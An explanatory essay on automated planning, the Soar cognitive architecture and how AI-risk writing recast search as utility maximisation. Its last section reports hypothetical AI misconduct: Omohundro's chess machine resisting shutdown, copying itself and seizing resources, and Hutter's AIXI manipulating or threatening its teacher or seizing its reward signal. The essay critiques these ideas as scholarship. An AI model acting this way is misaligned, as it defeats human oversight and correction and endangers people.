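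FF moves to a state with a lower estimate as soon as it finds one, and does not backtrack. In the two-box problem, moving to room 2 with A leaves the estimate at 4, so FF looks one action further and finds that putting A down lowers it to 3. If this strategy leads to a dead end, FF starts again with a complete search. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, a 2011 study of the technique, credits this kind of heuristic with solving problems far larger than any earlier domain-independent planner could handle.

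LAMA won the 2008 competition's track for planners that accept any valid plan. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, combined FF's estimate with landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "Holding A" and "holding B" are landmarks in the two-box problem. LAMA favours states that have passed many landmarks, and alternates between this measure and FF's. It also satisfices first, searching quickly for any plan, and then runs a series of searches to improve on it. These score each state by g + w × h, which is A*'s score with the estimate multiplied by a weight, w. A large w favours speed, and LAMA lowers it from one search to the next to find lower-cost plans. Richter and Westphal found that estimates based on action costs had drawbacks as well as benefits, since in some domains a search that ignored cost solved far more problems.

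### Planners today

*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen et al., 2026) measured progress by running 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers. The problems came from 42 domains, and each planner had 30 minutes per problem. HSP solved 37 problems, FF solved 537, the 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron (2023) solved 953. HSP's score is probably a poor measure of its central idea, because HSP2, its successor from only two years later, solved 299. Progress since 2008 has been steady, but it has not made the older ideas obsolete. LAMA came fourth of 22 in one track of the 2023 competition. System R, a planner from 2000, solved all 30 problems in one domain from 2008, where almost none of the others solved more than 20.

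These planners accept any plan that works. Guaranteeing the shortest plan is harder, and Pereira and colleagues recently improved on this by having a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a heuristic for each domain. For a lift that carries passengers, the heuristic counts two actions for everyone still waiting, one for everyone already aboard, and one for each other floor where the lift must stop. The model must also write a proof that its heuristic never overestimates the number of actions left, which a separate program, Lean, checks. A* with these heuristics solved 281 of 900 problems from the 2023 competition, against 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that works from the problem description alone. On three new domains, it solved 67 of 270 problems, against Scorpion's 51. Language models can also write plans directly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*,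 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that the best of them did slightly better than competition winners when any valid plan was acceptable.

### Does intelligent action consist of carrying out plans?

From the 1970s on, critics argued that this kind of research misunderstood action. They doubted that people and animals, whose surroundings change while they act, compute a sequence of steps and then execute it.

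SRI's researchers had met this problem in practice early, because Shakey's actions often failed to produce the state that STRIPS expected. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971), published in the same year as the planner itself, describes a program that handles these failures. Before execution, the program works backwards through the plan and calculates which facts must be true at each point for the remaining actions to succeed. After each action, it checks these sets of facts, starting with the goal and moving back towards the start of the plan. It resumes the plan at the first set whose facts are all true, and calls the planner again if there is no such set.

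In the two-box example, suppose the robot's hand slips as it tries to pick up B. The latest set of facts that holds is the one for "pick up B", so the robot tries again. If someone carries B into room 2 while the robot is on its way back, the goal is already true and the robot stops. But if someone returns A to room 1 while the robot is picking up B, none of the sets holds, because the original plan doesn't allow for the robot holding B while A still has to be moved. STRIPS then has to make a new plan from the current situation.

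Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, made the best-known case against plans in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of people using a photocopier whose help system treated their actions as steps in a particular plan. The system could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button, and when people were doing something outside the plan, the mismatch could go unnoticed for some time. Suchman concluded that people consult and adapt plans, but plans do not determine what they do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once in the water she relies on her skill and responds to the river.

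Shakey's monitor addresses part of this objection reasonably well. It skips steps that have become unnecessary, repeats steps that failed, and abandons a plan that no longer applies. It also has limits, which Suchman's photocopier illustrates well. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged that the monitor assumes the robot's sensors are correct and does not look for more information when it cannot tell whether a fact is true. More recent systems follow the same cycle of planning, acting and replanning. At ICAPS 2026, a conference on automated planning, researchers demonstrated one that replans for several drones during search-and-rescue and surveillance missions.

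Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to show that an agent could do without plans. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees, which move unpredictably. Pengi kept no complete map of the game. It identified objects by their role at that moment, such as "the bee I am attacking", and chose its next move based on what was currently visible. Chapman had another reason to distrust planning. He had proved that no program can always decide whether a plan exists for problems written in a more expressive format than Bylander's.

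Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that Pengi still used symbols, because a label that picks out a bee and guides the program's behaviour towards it designates that bee in exactly Newell and Simon's sense. This defends the physical symbol system hypothesis but not the heuristic search hypothesis, since Pengi did not search through sequences of moves. A better defence of planning is that Bylander's results apply to the problem of reaching a goal, whatever method an agent uses, so a reactive program cannot generally avoid them. It does well when its designers have built in the right responses. Fikes and Nilsson had already considered the suggestion that people should hand-code every routine a robot needs. They agreed that a large stock of routines was desirable, but any stock is finite, and a task just outside it requires the robot to combine routines in a new way.

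Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built his robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connected closely to the sensors. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third headed for distant places. No layer maintained a full model of the world, because the robot could look at the world instead. Defenders of planning can reply that a robot cannot look at a room it has not reached, or at the state it will be in after six more actions. They can add that Shakey already combined planning with routines that made their own corrections. But Brooks also argued, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), that AI researchers did the hardest part of the work themselves by deciding which few facts about a situation mattered and leaving the program to search among those.

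The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar point in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people know what is relevant because of their bodies, skills and concerns, and that no list of facts and rules can replace this background. A program that needs a rule for deciding which facts matter will need another for deciding when that rule applies. Execution monitoring partly answers this, since it automatically works out which facts the rest of a plan depends on, but it chooses only from the listed facts. After the robot knocks over the vase, the monitor checks the positions of the robot and the boxes, finds them as expected, and continues with the plan.

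## Soar: a general agent built on problem spaces

Soar is a program for building agents that treats every task as a search through a state space. When it lacks the knowledge to make a decision, it treats that decision as another task and searches for an answer. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started work on it in the early 1980s, and a group that Laird co-leads still maintains it, which makes it the most sustained attempt to build a general agent on the heuristic search hypothesis. Soar is a cognitive architecture, so its memories, decision procedure and learning mechanisms stay the same from task to task, and only the knowledge in its memories changes.

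Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) traced Soar's ancestry to the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, and listed eleven hypotheses behind its design. The first was the physical symbol system hypothesis. Another was that all goal-directed behaviour, even when routine, takes place in problem spaces. On this view, someone following a familiar recipe is searching, but she knows the right operator at every step and so never has to try an alternative.

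### The decision cycle

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory. Its skills take the form of if-then rules, such as "if a tile is next to the blank space, propose moving it there". A decision cycle has three steps:

1. Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, and this continues until no new rule matches. Some rules propose operators. Others add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another, or that Soar should reject an operator altogether.
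2. A fixed decision procedure combines the preferences and selects one operator.
3. The rules for carrying out that operator fire and change the state.

A programmer can add a rule without rewriting the others, because the decision procedure uses whatever preferences are present. Laird and colleagues used this to reproduce means-ends analysis, A* and many other search methods with a few rules each. For hill climbing, which always moves to the best neighbouring state, they needed only a way to compare states and a preference for operators that lead to better ones.

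Soar reaches an impasse when its preferences do not settle which operator to choose, because several operators tie, the preferences conflict, or every candidate is rejected. It also reaches an impasse when no rule can carry out the operator it has selected. Soar then creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse, with its own state space, and runs the same decision cycle there. If it reaches an impasse in the subgoal, it creates another subgoal below it. Laird and colleagues called this universal subgoaling, because any decision can become the object of a search. The General Problem Solver could set a subgoal of making an operator applicable, but not one of deciding which operator to choose.

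A subgoal ends as soon as Soar can make the original decision, whatever the reason. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of an agent deciding which of several blocks to add to a tower. If a person takes away all the blocks but one, the rules withdraw the other proposals, the impasse disappears and the agent picks up the remaining block. Soar therefore avoids one of the faults that critics found in planners, which was to keep deliberating about a situation that had changed.

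### A tie between three moves

Laird and colleagues' main example is the eight puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one blank space in a three-by-three frame. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the blank until they match a goal:

```
Start        Goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

The three possible first moves are 6 down, 5 left and 7 right. If Soar has rules that propose these moves but none that rank them, the result is a tie, and Soar creates a subgoal of choosing between them. Its default rules provide three operators for this subgoal, one to evaluate each move. Choosing which move to evaluate first could cause another tie, and so on forever. To prevent this, the default rules mark the three operators as equally good, and Soar picks one at random.

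Say it picks the evaluation of 6 down. No rule gives the value of this move, so Soar reaches a second impasse and creates a second subgoal. There it tries the move on an imagined copy of the board. A rule then scores the result: 1 if the tile has moved into its place in the goal, −1 if it has moved out of its place, and 0 otherwise. Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way:

| Move | Before | After | Score |
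|---|---|---|---|
| 6 down | out of place | in place | 1 |
| 5 left | in place | out of place | −1 |
| 7 right | in place | out of place | −1 |

Further rules turn these scores into preferences for 6 down over the other two moves. These preferences break the tie, so both subgoals disappear and Soar makes the move on the actual board.

Soar looks only one move ahead here, and the score is a fallible heuristic. On the next turn, moving tile 8 down and moving tile 1 right both score 0, so Soar chooses between them at random. Only moving tile 8 down is part of the shortest solution, which takes five moves in all.

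### Chunking

Soar learns from subgoals through a mechanism called chunking, which stores each result as a new rule. It works backwards from the result through the rules that produced it, and collects the facts they tested that were already in working memory before the subgoal began. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. In plain English, the rule it learns from evaluating 6 down is:

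*If Soar is evaluating a move that slides a tile into the blank space, and that space is the tile's place in the goal, give the move a value of 1.*

The rule doesn't include the number 6 or the direction "down", because no rule in the subgoal tested them. It therefore also applies to the last three moves of the shortest solution (2 right, 1 up and 8 left), and Soar can score those moves without trying them on an imagined board.

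The higher subgoal, which resolved the tie, also produces rules. These compare the current board directly with the goal and create a preference for the better move. If Soar faces the same three moves again, these rules fire immediately, and it selects 6 down without reaching an impasse that would require look-ahead.

In one experiment, from a different starting position, Soar examined 20 states without learning, 15 with learning, and 10 when it solved the puzzle again. After learning only from a different puzzle, it examined 16. The learned rules let Soar reach the same decisions faster, but they also preserve any faults in the scoring, such as favouring a bad move. Later researchers trained neural networks on the results of search for a similar purpose, though chunking produces separate rules that a person can read.

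### R1-Soar

Laird and colleagues also tested whether Soar could do the work of an expert system, a program that applies many rules taken from human specialists. They chose R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to decide how to fit together the components of a customer's computer. R1 had about 3,300 rules and a database of more than 7,000 component descriptions. The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16 per cent of R1's functions.

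The researchers began with 232 rules, which covered Soar's default knowledge and the configuration task but contained no specialist advice about which operator to choose. They then added two rules of advice, and later eight more. The table gives the number of decision cycles Soar took to configure one small order:

| Rules of advice | Without learning | With learning | Same order again |
|---|---|---|---|
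| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

At roughly one cycle per second, the slowest run took almost half an hour. The results fit Newell and Simon's view that knowledge replaces search. The researchers were surprised by how little advice Soar needed. Chunking achieved part of the same effect without human help, but it needed 59 new rules because its rules were more specific than the handwritten ones. The final column is less impressive than it looks because Soar had already solved that exact order.

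A larger version, covering about a quarter of R1, is a better test of whether rules learned from one order helped with others. Soar worked through 15 typical orders, keeping the rules it learned from each. On the first pass with learning, it took 14 per cent fewer cycles on average, mainly because rules learned early in an order helped later in the same order. Rules learned from one order had little effect on the others, and some were too general and misdirected the search. After a second pass, repeating the same orders took 84 per cent fewer cycles than at the start. Laird and colleagues found that many handwritten rules tested for particular numbers when they could have compared two values, so the rules learned from them applied to fewer orders.

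### When learned rules slow the program down

Counting decisions doesn't measure the computation each one takes. Before every decision, Soar has to find the rules that match working memory, and each learned rule adds to this work. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed that Soar could need fewer decisions after learning and still take much longer to run. They traced the slowdown to "expensive chunks", learned rules that take a lot of computation to match.

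Suppose, for example, that a learned rule uses ten conditions to describe a route through a grid of streets, and each condition requires a crossing to be a neighbour of the previous one. Every crossing has four neighbours, so the program may have to follow 4^10 chains of crossings, or about a million, to find the ones that fit. Chunking has removed the search from Soar's decisions, but the same combinatorial explosion now occurs when Soar matches a single rule.

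Tambe and his colleagues remedied this by allowing each attribute of an object only one value. A crossing could have one northern neighbour and one eastern neighbour, but not four values for a single "neighbour" attribute. Each condition then matches at most one crossing, and ten conditions take about ten checks. However, the rules become less general. A rule for going north and then east no longer covers going east and then north, so Soar has to learn more rules.

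Steven Minton had studied the wider difficulty, known as the utility problem, in Prodigy, a planner that learned rules to guide its search. He estimated the value of each rule as follows:

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of matching it

If a rule saves 100 milliseconds but applies to only one decision in 50, it saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision. If checking it takes 3 milliseconds per decision, the rule slows the planner down overall. Prodigy estimated these quantities as it ran and discarded rules that took more time than they saved, whereas Soar kept every chunk.

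Laird reports that in the current version of Soar, the gains from chunking far exceed the small overhead of the analysis that creates the rules. The time spent on matching, however, still limits how people can use Soar. He explains that facts need a separate long-term memory because matching becomes much slower as working memory grows.

### Newell's theory of the mind and the simulated pilots

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychologists should try to explain perception, memory, learning and problem solving with a single theory instead of a separate one for each experiment. He offered Soar as a candidate. In his account, retrieving knowledge with a rule takes a person about 10 milliseconds, selecting and applying an operator takes about 100, and work in a subgoal takes a second or more. People therefore search only when they don't recognise what to do, and practice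 gradually turns searching into recognition.

An earlier version of chunking had reproduced a well-known pattern in human practice, where people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. This is good evidence for chunking as a model of practice, but Soar is harder to test as a theory of the whole mind. Researchers write most of a model's rules, so when the model behaves like a person, the cause may be the rules rather than the architecture. Soar's developers have since put more effort into building capable agents than into modelling human behaviour. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes this as the main difference in purpose between Soar and ACT-R, the other long-running cognitive architecture.

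The largest Soar agents were simulated military pilots. Between 1992 and 1997, researchers built TacAir-Soar to fly fixed-wing aircraft in training exercises and RWA-Soar to fly helicopters. Together, the two systems could carry out every kind of US tactical air mission in simulation, change missions in flight and communicate in standard military language. In 1997 they took part in a 48-hour exercise that trained active-duty personnel. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules, so it shows what Soar can do when people supply detailed knowledge of a profession, but it is weaker evidence that Soar can learn one for itself.

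### New memories and reinforcement learning

In 1987 Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules and learned only by chunking. Laird and his collaborators have since added two more long-term memories. Semantic memory stores facts, such as the layout of a building. Episodic memory stores snapshots of the agent's experience, so a robot can recall where it last saw an object. They have also added a system for images and spatial relations, which lets an agent simulate moving an object and check whether it would hit something.

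Reinforcement learning gives Soar another way to choose between operators. Some rules attach a number to an operator, an estimate of the future reward from choosing it. After each step, Soar moves this number towards the sum of the reward it received and the reward it expects from its next choice. If the estimate was 5 and the sum is 7, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 5.2. The aim is to maximise future reward, but Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences leave the choice open. A programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and a robot running Soar will follow it however much reward it expects from the move.

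These additions in effect abandon two of the eleven hypotheses of 1987: that rules are the right form for all long-term knowledge, and that chunking is the general learning mechanism. They also reduce the role of search. An agent at an impasse may look ahead, but it may also retrieve a fact, recall a similar occasion or ask a person.

Rosie, an agent under development since 2011, relies heavily on asking for instruction. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including Sudoku and tic-tac-toe, from instructions in restricted English. A teacher explains the goal, the legal moves and any special terms, and Rosie can generalise from a single lesson. It has also run on mobile robots and learned to make deliveries.

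### Joining Soar to language models

Language models hold a great deal of general knowledge that Soar agents lack, and recent projects combine the two. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a language model translates between English and Soar's symbols and answers questions that require common sense. The Soar agent can check the model's answers against what it knows about the current situation. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that calls a language model when Soar reaches an impasse. This fits Soar's original design well, since an impasse occurs when the agent's own knowledge runs out. However, combining it with chunking is risky because a wrong answer could become a permanent rule.

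Language models can also write the rules. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used Gemini and Qwen models to turn a description of a problem into Soar rules. Soar ran the rules, and a second component used the record of the run to suggest improvements for the next attempt. They tested the system on the water jug problem, which involves measuring out an amount such as 1 litre with 5-litre and 3-litre jugs. The system produced working rules more than 86 per cent of the time and found heuristics that solved the problem in about twice the minimum number of decision cycles, roughly a thousandth of the number the baseline methods needed.

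The task was easy, though. Those two jugs allow only 24 combinations of whole litres, so even a simple systematic search would finish quickly. Soar could already solve the water jug problem in 1987, and Yuan and colleagues gave their models access to Soar's tutorials and a working solution to start from. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can write valid Soar rules and improve them, but only weak evidence that it could do so for a task nobody had coded before.

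Soar has also influenced work on agents built around language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) presents Soar as a standard example of how to organise an agent's memories and decisions, and proposes a similar organisation for these agents.

### Why Soar agents remain specialised

Soar has controlled more than 20 kinds of robot, but its agents still do well mainly on tasks that people have carefully defined for them. One explanation is that writing rules is slow and requires expertise, as Yuan and colleagues argue. TacAir-Soar supports this explanation, but R1-Soar improved greatly with only ten extra rules, so the number of rules cannot fully explain the limitation.

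People also decide how an agent represents its task. When the board in one version of the eight puzzle was represented as a grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 learned rules to reach a fixed goal from any starting position. It needed only 61 after Laird and colleagues changed the representation to record how tiles and positions relate to one another. Brooks's complaint that researchers do the hardest part themselves applies here, because Soar did not find the better representation.

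Weak perception is another possible cause, but many of the tasks in which Soar needs help, such as learning a new board game, involve very little perception. Soar has no built-in way to learn categories from what it sees, so an agent depends on its programmers or other software to identify objects, though a separate vision system can do this.

The lack of learning from raw data seems to me the more basic limitation.

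Chunking creates rules that let an agent reach conclusions faster when it could already reach them. New knowledge has to come from outside, through perception, reward or instruction, and the agent needs suitable rules to make use of it. For example, a Soar agent could see a thousand chairs without forming the concept of a chair unless someone had given it a way to do so.

Laird's own assessment is similar. He rated Soar on 15 capabilities that he considers important for a general agent, and gave it a "yes" for eight, a "partial" for five and a "no" for two (a sense of self and a stock of common-sense knowledge). Newell had given Soar a "yes" for learning in 1990, but Laird gave it a "partial" because agents need a design that allows for learning and do not pick up new tasks from scratch. He also warned that his ratings might be generous, since a few successful demonstrations do not prove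 that a capability works across every task.

After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird wrote that essential elements still seemed to be missing. Above all, he thought it lacked the ability to "bootstrap", or to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. Even Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance, and cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. A language model can supply much of the missing common-sense knowledge. It may also suggest new concepts and operators, but the agent would then get them from a network trained on human text rather than from its own search.

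## How search became maximisation in writing about AI risk

The idea of a machine that maximises over outcomes developed in a few texts written between 1995 and 2008. These texts replaced the pass-or-fail goals of programs like STRIPS with a ranking of outcomes, and the programs' small worlds with the whole world. They also gave much less weight to the amount of computation required. They borrowed openly from economics and from game-playing programs. Their link to Newell and Simon's hypothesis is less direct, and is sometimes only a resemblance.

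### From a test to a ranking

The idea of giving outcomes numerical values comes from economics. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, every outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that she always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

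An order of preference is not enough for such choices. Suppose a traveller would rather reach the station early than on time, and would rather arrive on time than miss her train. The main road always gets her there on time. A short cut gets her there early seven times in ten, but makes her miss the train the other three. If arriving early is worth 10, arriving on time 8 and missing the train 0, the short cut has an expected utility of 7, so she takes the main road. If arriving on time is worth only 6, she takes the short cut, although her order of preference is the same.

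Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made this theory central to AI in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook. Their rational agent takes the action it expects to score highest on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The book still covers A* and STRIPS-style planning as ways of building such an agent. But Russell and Norvig treat a goal as a crude preference that only separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones. An agent needs a utility function when its goals conflict, as speed and safety do, or when it cannot be certain of achieving them.

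Uncertainty also turns a pass-or-fail goal into something an agent can maximise. If a delivery robot assigns a utility of 1 to delivering a parcel and 0 to failing, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that it works. A satisficing robot might accept the first plan with a 95 per cent chance of success, but a maximising robot will prefer a plan with a 96 per cent chance, and will prefer 96.1 per cent to that, even if gaining the last tenth of a percentage point means locking everyone else out of the corridor.

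### Omohundro's drives

Russell and Norvig recommended designing AI systems as rational agents. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems would come to behave like rational agents whatever their original design. His earlier paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), had traced the rational agent architecture to von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

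He went through the steps in a conference talk in March 2008, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An intelligent system, as he defines it, takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It makes no difference whether people build it from neural networks, theorem provers or if-then rules like Soar's. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system that can change its own software will try to improve it, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards.
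2. A careless change could alter its goals, so it will study its own workings and state its goals explicitly.
3. Its goals will sometimes conflict. A robot that plays both chess and draughts has to weigh one against the other, and a utility function supplies the weights.
4. It will remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources.

To illustrate the last step, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such weaknesses, and Omohundro thought that markets and natural selection make behaviour more rational in this way. But they remove only the weaknesses that someone is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect itself could look for all its weaknesses, so he expected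 it to come closer to the economists' ideal.

Omohundro then asked what such a machine would do if its only goal were to win games of chess. It would resist being switched off, because it wins no games while it is off. It would try to copy itself onto other computers and acquire more resources, since its goal gives no weight to the people it might harm. It would also protect its utility function, just as a machine that loved books would not let anyone turn it into one that burned them. He called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show other agents that it had done so, to deter attacks.

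The argument is weakest where it infers from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not imply this by itself. An agent with circular preferences loses resources only if it acts on them repeatedly or meets someone who exploits them, and repairing them also takes resources. Omohundro accepted the last point, since he expected a machine to remove its irrationalities only if this did not take too many resources. The theorem also places no limits on what an agent cares about. An agent that cares only about its next move in chess can be perfectly consistent, and it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off after the game.

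Omohundro drew explicitly on economics, and he later cited Russell and Norvig's textbook as well. *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a set of slides from his company Self-Aware Systems, lists von Neumann and Morgenstern among the sources of rational decision making, then describes a "Modern Approach to AI" that begins with having a utility function and a model. His work also influenced the textbook. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes a passage in which Russell and Norvig cite the chess example and conclude that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

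### AIXI and the space of all computable worlds

A planner like STRIPS can only consider facts and actions that a person has described. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed this restriction with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and considers every world that a computer program could simulate.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls an agent a "cybernetic system", a control loop with an input, an output and an internal state. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control by feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off, without searching through possible futures. Hutter's agent uses the same kind of loop, but it also receives rewards and looks ahead.

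In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It operates for m cycles in all. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice of action in a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w

w = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

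The second line gives a weight to each possible history. Each program q represents a world, and U is a computer that runs it. A program counts towards a history's weight if, given AIXI's actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in that history. Its contribution halves with each bit added to its length, ℓ(q), so simpler worlds count for more. Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of weighting hypotheses in 1964. AIXI learns by ruling out programs that contradict anything it has already observed.

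The first line is the search. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. Each Σ averages over what might happen next, and each max selects the best action AIXI could then take. AIXI works through every possible sequence to the end of its life and takes the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the world that program describes. Of two buttons, the left one gives a reward of 1 in both worlds, while the right one gives nothing in the likelier world and 4 in the other.

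With one cycle left, AIXI presses the left button, because 1 is more than the right button's average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With two cycles left, the best plan that starts with the left button earns 2. If AIXI starts with the right button, it learns which world it is in. In the more likely world, it then switches to the left button and earns 1 in total. In the other, it presses the right button again and earns 8 in total. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so AIXI tries the right button first. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because its look-ahead already includes the value of information.

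Here Hutter acknowledges a debt to classical AI. He identifies the alternation of averaging and maximising as expectimax, citing Russell and Norvig's textbook and 1966 work by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Expectimax resembles the search in a chess program, with chance in place of the opponent. But he rejects the foundations of much of classical AI. In a passage he admits is a caricature, he says that early AI took a wrong turn towards deductive logic, and names Nilsson, one of the inventors of A* and STRIPS, among those who led it there. His list of AIXI's intellectual ancestors omits Newell and Simon but includes Bayes, Turing, Solomonoff and Richard Bellman, who developed the mathematics of sequential decisions.

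AIXI's states are complete histories of everything it has done and observed, so nobody has to choose which facts to include. The programs it considers include ones that simulate a room with a vase in the doorway, but AIXI would avoid breaking the vase only if breaking it reduced its reward.

Hutter saw that this could be a problem. He imagined releasing a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI into society. He thought it would probably improve itself, and listed manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way to get more reward. He left open whether such agents would be friendly or psychopathic, but argued that a precise definition would let researchers study the question mathematically.

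Other writers on AI risk had a slightly different agent in mind. AIXI maximises a signal it receives, so it might do best by seizing control of the signal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside such agents and considers a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. Omohundro made a similar distinction. A chess robot whose goal is a high number in its internal record of wins can change the number, while one whose goal is to win actual games has to play them.

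### Why Hutter ignored the cost of computation

Hutter began by assuming a machine with unlimited computing power, which Newell and Simon had excluded from their subject. He pointed out that unlimited power would make perfect chess trivial, but that people would still not know how to build a machine that drives a car or survives in the wild, because nobody had defined those problems precisely. He therefore wanted to define ideal behaviour first and then look for practical approximations, much as chess programs approximate a complete search of the game.

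AIXI is far beyond the capacity of any real machine. For an agent about as complex as a person, Hutter suggested a lifetime of around 2^32 cycles, with 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and input in each. That gives 2^(2^48) possible histories, a number with about 85 trillion digits. Even a machine that could examine them all could not run AIXI exactly, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever produce its next output. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXItl, which does better than any other agent with the same limits on computing time, t, and program length, l. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l, so even a program length limit of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10^30.

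The version that researchers ran went back to selective search. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues described in 2011, replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictive models. It samples possible futures instead of examining them all, and takes more samples for promising actions. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

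The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent also depends on how AIXI weights the possible worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a weighting that makes AIXI almost certain it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then never departs from the policy, so it never discovers its mistake. Researchers still use AIXI as a theoretical limit. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is the upper bound on a measure of intelligence, although neither the agent nor the measure is computable.

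Russell himself took limited computation seriously. The textbook treats perfect rationality as a starting point for analysis and acknowledges that it is unattainable in complicated environments. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell proposes a different aim, bounded optimality, which means finding the best program for a particular machine, given that it can do only so much computation before the world changes. This is much closer to Newell and Simon's concern with limited systems, though it still involves maximising.

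Omohundro later argued that limits on computation make little difference to his conclusion. Almost any goal requires time, energy and materials, he reasoned, so a system of limited intelligence would have nearly the same drives. He noted that even insects with fixed responses are good at escaping predators. This example supports self-protection better than the other drives on his list, since evolution selected insects for survival and machines need not be selected for it.

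### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a way to describe a system's power without knowing how it works. In *Optimization* (2008), he observed that only a very small fraction of the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a vehicle. Planning also involves hitting a tiny target in a huge search space, and he gave the example of chess, where few of the legal moves are winning ones.

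Newell and Simon had made much the same observation about chess moves, but there is no record of Yudkowsky borrowing it from them. His post does not mention them, and by 2008 "search space" was common vocabulary. He gives more attention to natural selection, which produces organisms far better at reproducing than random strings of DNA would be, though it has no mind and makes no plans.

He defined the measure more fully that October in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them:

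optimization power in bits = log₂(size of the outcome space / number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If a system reaches the second-best of eight outcomes, two outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, counting that one. The system has therefore exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization power. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst none. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one reached, the figure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good.

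The formula applies equally to a chess program, a person or natural selection. Yudkowsky thought this suited discussions of risk because the danger depends on what a system can bring about, such as human extinction, and not on whether people consider it too mechanical to be intelligent. The measure also helps predict outcomes. Someone playing Deep Blue can be confident it will win without knowing which moves it will make.

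The number of bits depends heavily on how one counts the outcomes. If some are more likely than others without any optimization, the calculation needs a default probability for each. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the right default probabilities is most of the problem. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The post considers ways to include utilities but finds faults in each. With one of them, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring can make any action's score as low as one likes.

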